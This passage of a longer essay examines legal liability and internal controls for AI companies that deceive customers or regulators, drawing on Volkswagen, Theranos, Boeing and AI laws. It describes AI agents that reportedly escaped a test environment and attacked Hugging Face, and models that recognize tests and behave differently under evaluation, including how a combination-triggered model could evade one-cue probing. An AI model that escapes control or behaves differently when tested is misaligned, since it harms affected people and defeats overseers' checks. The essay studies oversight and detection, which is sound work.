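Anthropic was more open about a similar limit in Fable 5.2. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which said Anthropic had restricted the model's training in some AI research skills, leaving it at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those skills. Users still accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, and Breunig attributes the distrust largely to the hidden limits in Fable 5. Even so, announcing a limit at launch is a much better defense than disclosing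 it in a paragraph deep in a system card.

Disclosure to customers also does not help the people their agents mislead. In the cabinet example, the fake return label went to the user's friend, who had not chosen the agent and had no reason to look up its system card.

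## Personal liability for executives and engineers

When a company pays a fine for deceiving people, its shareholders bear most of the loss. The managers who approved the release may lose nothing, and some will have left the company by then. Prosecutors can also charge those managers personally, and a person, unlike a company, can go to prison. But prosecutors have to prove what each person did and, with rare exceptions, what they knew.

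### The charges a release manager could face

American prosecutors would probably start with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison per count. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, an intent to defraud, and an electronic message sent to carry out the scheme. The law fits lies to customers and investors better than lies to regulators, because the US Supreme Court held in 2000 that a license is not property in the hands of the government that issues it.

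Other laws cover lies to regulators. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency risks up to five years in prison. This applies even to voluntary statements, so an AI company employee who gave federal testers an invented refusal rate could commit this crime even if no law required the test. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, the offense Cruise admitted, carries up to 20 years. People who agreed to the plan but left the lying to someone else can be charged with conspiracy.

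All of these crimes require a guilty state of mind, so a policy officer who signs a false statement in good faith has committed none of them. But under the doctrine of willful blindness, an officer who deliberately avoided learning that the statement was false can be treated as having known.

The responsible-corporate-officer doctrine goes further by allowing an executive to be convicted without proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined $250. Park had known about the problem and delegated it, but prosecutors only had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that preventing the violation was impossible.

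Prosecutors have also used the doctrine against executives whose company deceived people. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, which made the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding after the company admitted that some employees had marketed the drug as less addictive than other opioids. The three did not admit knowing about this marketing. They paid a total of $34.5 million and avoided prison. But two egg company executives were each sentenced to three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

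These convictions rest on food and drug law, under which a first offense without intent is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison. AI software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device under the same law, so an executive whose company sold a misbranded diagnostic model could face this kind of charge. The doctrine doesn't extend to most chatbots or coding agents.

### Volkswagen's engineers and executives

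The United States imprisoned two people over Volkswagen's emissions software. One was James Liang, an engineer who had worked for the company for 35 years. DW reported that prosecutors wanted at most three years and a $20,000 fine, but the judge imposed 40 months and $200,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, the judge's sentence took Liang's cooperation into account.

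The other was Oliver Schmidt, whose job included dealing with American regulators. In the summer of 2015, he joined discussions about how to answer their questions without revealing the defeat device, according to the plea agreement quoted in DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. IndustryWeek reported that Schmidt asked for a 40-month sentence, claiming that bosses had coached him to lie. Judge Sean Cox gave him seven years and a $400,000 fine, the most the plea deal allowed. Cox told Schmidt, "You saw this as your opportunity to shine" (Fortune, 2017), but also said that "senior management has not been held accountable" (Ratchet+Wrench, *Former VW Manager Sentenced to Seven Years in Emissions Cheating Scandal*, 2017).

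Geography was part of the reason. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen, 16-CR-20394* lists six executives whom a grand jury indicted in January 2017. Authorities had arrested Schmidt four days earlier. The other five lived in Germany, which normally does not extradite its citizens (GBH, 2017). Two of them, Jens Hadler and Heinz-Jakob Neusser, eventually stood trial in Braunschweig, Germany.

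In May 2025, after nearly four years of hearings, the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud. Hadler, who had led diesel engine development from 2007 to 2011, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). An emissions specialist and Neusser received suspended sentences, with Neusser's set at 15 months (RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal*). Schmidt, who had worked directly for Neusser in 2015, received a harsher sentence of seven years in prison. The two men faced different charges in different legal systems, so the gap doesn't prove that rank protected Neusser.

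The defendants blamed one another and the company's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. heise online's *Emissions fraud* reports that the engineers said their superiors had imposed the manipulation on them. Management said it had only told them to solve the "problems" and had never insisted on illegal methods. If management's account is true, such an order would give a prosecutor very little evidence against the managers.

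The highest-ranking person convicted so far in the diesel scandal is Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi. In 2023 he admitted allowing cars with the software to remain on sale after the scandal became public, according to DW. A Munich court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal* reports that the conviction survived an appeal.

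Stadler's lawyer said that the former chief executive had not known of the manipulation but had recognized it as a possibility (BusinessLIVE (2023)). German law punishes fraud only if it is intentional, although BusinessLIVE called the offense "fraud by negligence". The weakest form of intent, conditional intent, is enough, and it covers someone who thinks a harmful result is possible and accepts it. An American court applying the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness would require more, so Stadler's admission might not have established knowledge in the United States.

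Winterkorn has never faced a verdict. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation, which he denies. In July 2025 the court provisionally ended the proceedings because of his health, though they can resume if he recovers (The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025)). The proceedings were still on hold in November 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*.

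In a 2021 civil settlement, Winterkorn also agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, less than 0.04% of the €30 billion that the scandal cost. Insurers agreed to pay the company about €270 million. The settlement with Winterkorn is still uncertain. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2025 that the shareholders' approval of it may be void (Bloomberg Law, *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO*, 2025), because Volkswagen had not let them ask about the assets of Winterkorn and Stadler.

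Less prominent defendants have often settled. In the fourth Braunschweig trial, prosecutors originally accused eleven people but dropped the cases against eight in return for payments. The fifth trial opened in late November 2026 against six former managers and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the defeat device and failing to stop production and sales. A conviction on that charge would matter to a release manager at an AI company who discovers emergent deception, because it would punish people for letting sales continue rather than for building the device.

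### Theranos, Boeing and AI startups

Founders are much easier to convict. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and Ramesh Balwani was its president. In 2022 separate juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients. Holmes was sentenced to 11 years and three months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

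Some of the evidence against Holmes was unusually direct. She admitted in court that she had added drug companies' logos to reports Theranos sent out, though the companies had not endorsed them. Yet the jury acquitted her of the charges involving patients, whom she had not dealt with personally.

A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, of fraud. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. Forkner was the only person they charged, arguing that misleading the regulator had helped Boeing defraud its airline customers.

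The prosecutors' most striking evidence was a 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request.

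Prosecutors have also begun charging founders over false claims about AI. In April 2025 they accused Albert Saniger of telling investors that Nate, a shopping app, used AI to complete purchases when its automation rate was effectively zero. Contract workers in the Philippines allegedly did the work. According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate. If prosecutors can prove that, it would be strong evidence that he knew the claim was false.

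In June 2024, prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment startup Joonko, with fraud for allegedly inventing customers and forging documents to raise money. The SEC called it "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords", which seems fair, since most of the alleged lies were about customers and revenue rather than what the AI could do.

### Who gets convicted, and on what evidence

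| Person | Position | Outcome | Main evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Volkswagen engineer | 40 months in prison | Confessed and cooperated |
| Oliver Schmidt | Volkswagen's liaison with US regulators | 7 years in prison | Admitted helping to hide the device |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | 4½ years in prison, under appeal | Led the responsible department |
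| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of component development | 15 months, suspended, under appeal | Out of reach of US prosecutors |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive, Audi | 21 months, suspended | Admitted letting sales continue |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive, Volkswagen | No verdict | Unfit for trial |
| Elizabeth Holmes | Founder, Theranos | 11 years, 3 months in prison | Made false claims to investors personally |
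| Ramesh Balwani | President, Theranos | 12 years, 11 months in prison | Ran the laboratory and prepared forecasts |
| Mark Forkner | Chief technical pilot, Boeing | Acquitted | Disputed what he knew |
| Albert Saniger | Founder, Nate | Charged in 2025 | Allegedly hid the automation rate |
| Ilit Raz | Founder, Joonko | Charged in 2024 | Allegedly forged documents |

Personal liability seems to depend more on how directly someone took part in the lie than on rank. At a startup, the chief executive often lies to investors in person. At a company the size of Volkswagen, an engineer writes the software, a liaison answers the regulator, and the chief executive may never put anything incriminating in writing. Guilty pleas and cooperating witnesses also matter a great deal, as they did in the case against Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

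These cases are famous, but many corporate settlements lead to no individual prosecution. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined agreements that let companies avoid conviction in the United States between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged no employees in about two-thirds of them. Cruise's agreement fits that pattern so far.

### Nelson's argument about middle managers

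Nelson (2019) argues in *Disclosure-Driven Crime* that the law helps keep executives ignorant. American enforcement focuses on what companies tell regulators and investors, so the executives responsible for those statements benefit from not learning anything that would make the statements false. They demand results without asking about methods. Middle managers then organize the wrongdoing across departments and suppress dissent, and they often remain when the top officers leave. At Volkswagen, for instance, the deception outlasted several heads of engine development.

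Nelson would let conspiracy prosecutions reach further into companies and have judges tell juries more often that willful blindness can count as knowledge. But Nelson considers these partial fixes, and thinks it is more important to use social science to give employees at every level a stake in the company's ethics.

The convictions since then only partly support the argument. Nelson describes middle managers as coordinating wrongdoing "without consequence", but most of those given prison sentences in the Volkswagen case were engineers and managers below the board. However, eight people in a single case had their charges dropped in return for a payment, which is a fairly mild consequence. At Theranos and FTX, the people at the top took part directly, so Nelson's account fits large companies with many layers of management better than startups.

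Nelson's remedies also face objections. The legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, whom Nelson cites as opponents, value limited liability partly because it prevents wasteful fights over who inside a company should pay. Nelson replies that companies should still give up their profits from wrongdoing, but that losing those profits doesn't change behavior, so the individuals who coordinate the wrongdoing need to be liable too.

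A more practical worry is that jurors who are instructed on willful blindness may convict a manager who was merely careless. The Supreme Court required deliberate avoidance in *Global-Tech* partly to keep willful blindness distinct from carelessness. Broad conspiracy charges could also catch a junior engineer who objected, lost the argument and then did as instructed. Employees with a stake in whether the company behaves ethically still need some power to stop a release, which Volkswagen's engineers lacked.

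### What AI laws punish, and whom

The new AI laws rely heavily on disclosure, so Nelson's criticism applies to them too. California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own safety framework. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act does not penalize executives who personally approve false statements.

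New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach. The developer pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, even if they were only negligent. Ignorance is therefore a weaker defense than it is under American fraud law, but the Commission fines the provider, not its staff.

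California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance over OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the allegations include deceptive safety claims. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and that it deliberately removed safeguards during experiments. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

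The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign could be recklessness or willful blindness, while missing it might be negligence. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Even if that is true, OpenAI's assurances about monitoring could have been misleading, because a company can know its monitoring is weak without knowing about a particular escape. No court has yet tested these allegations.

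The state has sued two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let a plaintiff in California add defendants later. It has not named an executive or engineer, but it could, because California's unfair-competition law covers individuals who personally took part in an unlawful practice or controlled it. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted a million misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount.

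| Law | Maximum | Can it reach an individual employee? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| California unfair-competition law | $2,500 per violation | Yes, through participation or control |
| Wire fraud | 20 years in prison per count | Yes, with intent to defraud |
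| False statements to a federal agency | 5 years in prison | Yes, with knowledge |

An employee of an AI company who goes to prison for deception will therefore almost certainly go under a general criminal law.

### Are the penalties large enough?

Suppose a company that weighs only money has a one-in-three chance of being caught, roughly what one well-known estimate of detected corporate fraud implies. A $1 million fine then costs the company an average of

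1/3 × $1,000,000 ≈ $333,000

and deters only cheating that would earn less than that. If shipping a model a month earlier is worth $50 million, the penalty has to exceed $150 million. California would need to prove more than 150 separate violations of SB 53, each at the maximum. The European maximum reaches €150 million for a company with a turnover of €5 billion, so the EU can deter much larger gains, provided the Commission actually imposes fines near the limit.

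The calculation is different for an individual. Suppose a release manager will earn a $300,000 bonus if the model ships. The chance that someone discovers the deception is again one in three, and the chance that prosecutors then convict this manager is one in ten. A $400,000 fine, the amount Schmidt paid, has an expected cost of only about $13,000. To outweigh the bonus, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $9 million. A fine alone is unlikely to do that, but several years in prison and the end of a career might.

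Delay weakens the threat of punishment. Hadler left the diesel job in 2011 and was still appealing 15 years later. If the manager discounts future losses by 5% a year, a punishment 15 years away counts less than half as much as an immediate one, and the $9 million becomes almost $19 million.

Research on actual deterrence is less encouraging than the arithmetic. A 2014 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, led by the criminologist Sally Simpson, found little consistent evidence that laws or punitive sanctions alone deter corporate crime. A 2016 meta-analysis by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found more reliable effects when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and education. Much of this research concerns companies' regulatory violations, so we can't infer from it how well the threat of prison deters executives.

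The threat of personal liability may deter only some people. In a 1996 study by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson, participants read about hypothetical corporate crimes and estimated how likely they would be to commit them. Costs and benefits hardly mattered to those with strong moral objections, while the threat of punishment had more influence on those with weak objections.

The trial of Charlie Javice, who sold the student-finance startup Frank to JPMorgan Chase, produced a rare public account of an engineer deciding whether to take part in a fraud. Patrick Vovor, the company's head of engineering, testified that Javice asked him to make up customer data and assured him that nobody would end up in an orange jumpsuit. Vovor refused, perhaps because he feared prison, but Javice then paid an outside data scientist $18,000 to generate the data. A jury convicted her in 2025.

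Pardons reduce the expected punishment further. A jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, of defrauding investors with false claims about its technology. Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill because it couldn't drive under its own power. Milton received a four-year sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while prosecutors were seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution. Holmes has asked Trump to shorten her sentence.

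If the release manager expected a one-in-four chance of a pardon, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $12 million rather than $9 million. There seems to be no good study of whether pardons increase corporate fraud. If pardons go mainly to people with money or political connections, they will weaken the threat of punishment more for founders than for engineers. A president can't pardon violations of state law, so California's civil penalties would still apply.

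### When liability discourages candor

If the law punishes only knowing deception, people have a reason to avoid finding out whether their system is deceptive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a test will reveal a serious deception, and fixing it would delay the launch, costing $10 million. If the company runs the test and acts honestly on the result, its expected cost is $3 million. If it skips the test and ships, its expected penalty is zero. The willful blindness doctrine helps only if someone already strongly suspected the problem.

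A penalty for failing to test could correct this. With a penalty of F and a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected cost of skipping the test is 0.3 × 1/3 × F, or F/10. That exceeds $3 million only if F is above $30 million.

Liability can also discourage people from writing things down. Forkner's joking message became the center of a criminal case, and a cautious lawyer might tell AI researchers to keep their doubts about a model out of chat. But silence also hurts honest employees, since a written warning may be their best proof that they objected.

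Laws against false statements discourage candor less than laws that punish bad test results. A developer that publishes an embarrassing cheating rate has told the truth, and SB 53 protects even a mistaken statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can also avoid false statements by publishing nothing, so a false-statement rule works best alongside a duty to report particular results.

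American aviation combines punishment with protection for people who report mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who promptly reports having published a wrong refusal rate. A manager who knew the rate was wrong and told the engineer to keep quiet could still be prosecuted. Without such a rule, an engineer deciding whether to confess would see that Liang cooperated and was still sentenced to more than three years in prison.

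## Internal controls and outside checks before release

Prosecutors usually act years after a deceptive product goes on sale. A company can act much earlier, when it sets a target, decides whether to launch, or checks that customers are getting the model it tested. Outsiders can also check some of this if the company gives them access.

### Targets and pay

The easiest control is to stop demanding results that staff can't honestly deliver. Hino promised a fuel-economy figure before anyone knew how to reach it. An AI company can ask the people who will run a test whether the target is realistic, and decide in advance what happens if the model misses it. If the schedule already allows four extra weeks after a failed safety test, a tester can report a failure without disrupting the plan.

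The company can also commit to a test procedure in advance. In the earlier weapons benchmark example, a model with a true rate of 31% had about a 70% chance of meeting a 30% limit if staff ran the test three times and reported the lowest score. If the company commits to reporting the average of all three runs, the chance falls to about 20%. Also lowering the pass mark to 28%, to allow for measurement error, cuts it to less than 1%. However, a model with a true rate of 28%, which is within the limit, would then fail about half the time.

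Pay is harder to get right. A company can avoid tying bonuses to launch dates, or it can adopt a clawback, which takes bonuses back if a reported result turns out to be false. Listed American companies must recover executives' bonuses when they correct the accounts those bonuses were based on, but a false refusal rate in a system card doesn't trigger that rule. The accounting researcher Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies restated their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. In a later study, they found that managers had partly switched to ways of raising reported profits that the clawback didn't cover, such as cutting research spending. If an AI company clawed back bonuses for misreported benchmark scores, its staff might instead train the model on material resembling the benchmark, which raises the score without misreporting it.

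### The power to stop a launch

A release gate is an approval that a model must have before it ships. It works only if the people in charge of it can say no and nobody can overrule them for convenience. Volkswagen's engine developers approved their own software, and the gate that finally worked was the regulators' power to withhold a certificate.

People can also bypass pre-release checks. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, and journalists have reported three occasions when someone skipped the review or misdescribed it.

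- **The test in India.** Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tried out an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.
- **Three enhancements to GPT-4.** The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.
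- **GPT-4 Turbo.** Hagey also reported that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review unnecessary. The company's top lawyer did not back this up when Murati checked.

OpenAI's account of this period comes mainly from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which it commissioned after the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust, and that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or security. This finding concerns the directors' motives, not whether the safety reviews took place. The Indian test is the best established of the three incidents because Microsoft confirmed it. The other two rest on reports of private conversations, some with people who had fallen out with Altman.

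This suggests how a release review can fail, though it doesn't prove that anyone deceived customers. A company can call a launch a trial, an upgrade or a partner's product and then argue that it needs no review, so the rule has to cover all of these. Engineers can also program the company's servers to load only models that carry the review board's digital signature, so that no one can skip the review without deliberate tampering, even if they misunderstand what the lawyers said.

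In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a launch. This puts the final decision above the chief executive, but the committee still depends on staff to report what they find.

### Frimpong's "ethics suppression"

Reviewers can lose their influence even if everyone follows the procedure. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Frimpong describes several ways suppression can happen. Reviewers may be able to advise but not block, or they may get too little time. Commercial goals may take priority, and responsibility may be scattered among engineers, lawyers and policy staff.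 A company may also advertise an ethics team that has little internal authority.

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found this pattern at all four. The study used only public documents, such as company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic papers. Frimpong coded them alone, interviewed nobody, and acknowledges that these sources cannot show how the companies made decisions internally.

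A bigger problem is that Frimpong selected only companies with documented controversies or disputes over AI, so the study was unlikely to find one where oversight worked. At Microsoft, where conflict was less visible, Frimpong still concluded that mature governance does not remove the risk. If both open conflict and its absence support the theory, it's hard to see what would count against it. The list of mechanisms is still useful to a board, which has the internal records that Frimpong lacked. The board could check, for example, how many days reviewers had before each of the last ten launches and who answered their objections.

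### Matching the tested model to the released one

Approving a model achieves little if the company then ships a different one, as happened with Llama 4 and LMArena. A cryptographic fingerprint can guard against this. The standard function SHA-256, for example, computes a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size. Changing even one of a model's parameters will almost certainly produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same fingerprint.

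An outside evaluator could test a model and publish a fingerprint of its weights (the file of numerical parameters). An auditor could later compute the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers and compare the two.

| What the company does after the test | Fingerprint of the weights | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ships a different model | Changes | Yes |
| Retrains the model slightly | Changes | Yes |
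| Compresses the weights to save money | Changes | Yes, though the change may be harmless |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Stays the same | No |
| Gives testers the tested model and sends most customers to a cheaper one | Stays the same for the tested model | No |

The last two rows are realistic. Anthropic described methods for secretly weakening Claude Fable 5's answers, and two of them, altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, would have left the weights unchanged.

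A better fingerprint would cover everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt, the safety filters and the rules that decide which model handles a request. The servers could record the fingerprint of the configuration behind each answer, and an auditor could check a random sample. If 10% of customers' requests went to an untested configuration, a sample of 50 would miss it with a probability of only

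0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

This works only if the company cannot choose the sample or edit the records. Developers often change prompts and filters, so someone has to decide which changes require a new safety test.

Checking that the tested product matched the one sold would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars that regulators tested ran the same kind of software as customers' cars. To find an AI model that reacts to being tested, an evaluator has to look for changes in its behavior.

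### Varying one test cue at a time

Ferrara proposes a method called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The evaluator keeps the task the same, changes one suspected test cue at a time, and measures how much the model's behavior changes. The five kinds of cue are a test-like format, technical details such as the account or system prompt, the apparent identity of the user, resemblance to known test material, and signs of monitoring.

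Suppose the invented company's model refuses 98% of harmful requests when all five cues are present. The evaluator then sends 500 requests with each cue removed in turn.

| Cue removed | Refusal rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like format | 97% | 1 point |
| Evaluator's account | 81% | 17 points |
| Introduction as a researcher | 98% | 0 points |
| Resemblance to known tests | 97% | 1 point |
| Mention of monitoring | 97% | 1 point |

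With 500 requests per version, a one-point difference could easily be chance, but a 17-point difference could not. The evaluator would conclude, without seeing the model's weights or code, that something about the account triggers the change. A model that ignores test cues should produce only small changes in every row.

Ferrara likens AI testing of this kind to emissions testing after the Volkswagen scandal, when regulators began comparing laboratory results with results on the road. The comparison is helpful but only partly accurate. A road test changes everything at once, including speed, steering and hills, so the West Virginia researchers could measure how much the cars polluted in real driving but not what triggered the difference. Contag and colleagues had to analyze the software to find the trigger. Differential probing can point to the trigger, but it uses requests constructed by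 an evaluator, so it doesn't measure how the model treats actual customers. The closest equivalent to a road test would be scoring a random sample of real conversations, which only the developer can supply.

A model might also learn to recognize the probes, which Ferrara expects as the next step in an arms race. Ferrara adds that the method would miss a cue outside the five categories. Nobody has yet validated the method in an experiment.

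Changing one cue at a time can also miss a model that responds to combinations of cues. Suppose a model treats a request as a test whenever at least two of five cues are present. Removing one cue from a request with all five leaves four, and adding one to an ordinary request with none leaves only one, so the model's behavior doesn't change in either case. It would pass both checks even though it behaves differently in tests and in use. Trying every combination of the five cues would catch it, but takes 2^5 = 32 versions of each request. That is practical for short questions, but takes a lot of time and computing power for tasks that keep an agent busy for hours.

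### Internal audit

Somebody inside the company has to review all this evidence and be free to report it. Many large companies divide the work into three lines: product teams manage their own risks, risk and compliance staff oversee them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board rather than to management. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that developers of the most advanced models need internal auditors of this kind. The auditors could find risk controls that don't work and give directors information that hasn't passed through the executives they supervise.

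An audit would help where knowledge is divided among employees. At the invented company, an auditor with access to both the tester's and the engineer's records could compare the two refusal rates in an afternoon. Once the result reached the board, no senior manager or director could plausibly claim the company didn't know.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. The auditors whom Zweers and colleagues interviewed disagreed even about how to classify the opacity of AI systems. Wells Fargo had a large audit department throughout its fake accounts scandal, which is a warning that auditors can be captured or miss bad practices. In January 2025 a federal bank regulator fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million over failures connected with its sales practices.

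The wider evidence is somewhat more encouraging. The accounting researcher Matthew Ege found in 2015 that companies with more competent and independent internal auditors were less likely to have management misconduct. But well-run companies may hire better auditors, in which case the auditors would explain only part of the difference.

### Do compliance programs reduce misconduct?

Internal audit is usually one part of a compliance program, along with a code of conduct, training and a way to report concerns. Prosecutors reward companies for having such programs, but the evidence that they prevent misconduct is weak.

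In 2002, Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American companies' ethics programs with their workplace safety violations. They found no sign that the programs reduced violations, and suggested that some might be window dressing. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law, and found that the formal parts of a compliance system made a modest difference and that the way managers ran the company also mattered. In Muel Kaptein's 2015 survey of about 5,000 American workers, people saw less unethical behavior in organizations whose ethics programs had more components, though screening job applicants for ethics made no difference.

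These studies are hard to interpret, because a good program also finds more misconduct. Suppose two companies each commit ten violations a year. The one with a strong program finds and reports eight, while the other finds and reports two. A researcher who counted reported violations would conclude that the program had quadrupled them. Companies also tend to adopt programs after a scandal, which makes the programs look ineffective too.

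In 2012 psychologists reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed it at the top rather than the bottom. A team that included the original researchers later ran six more experiments and failed to find the effect. Other researchers then discovered that data in the original paper appeared to be fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. The position of a release manager's signature on a system card is therefore unlikely to matter, although the signature may later help a court decide what the manager knew.

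### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better evidence exists on outside auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

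Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of the payment method and the repeat measurements. But it is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

The auditor's access also matters, because a clean report from an auditor who saw only what the company selected is weak evidence that the company has nothing to hide. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for outside audits. At the lowest level, the auditor has limited time and access, much as in the best existing practice. At the highest, the auditor has continuous access, good enough to detect deception by the company.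 Customers could use grades like these to judge how much an audit could have found.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and models can recognize tests. Late testing also reveals little about what a company knew, because by then its staff have decided which results to investigate.

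METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had gone somewhat further. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions were justified. METR's staff acknowledged that these reviews had limits. Sato, who works there, wrote that redactions from its evaluation of GPT-5 had not affected its conclusions, but described the evaluation as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact."

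In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the research organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

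OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls and whether anyone could detect this in the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

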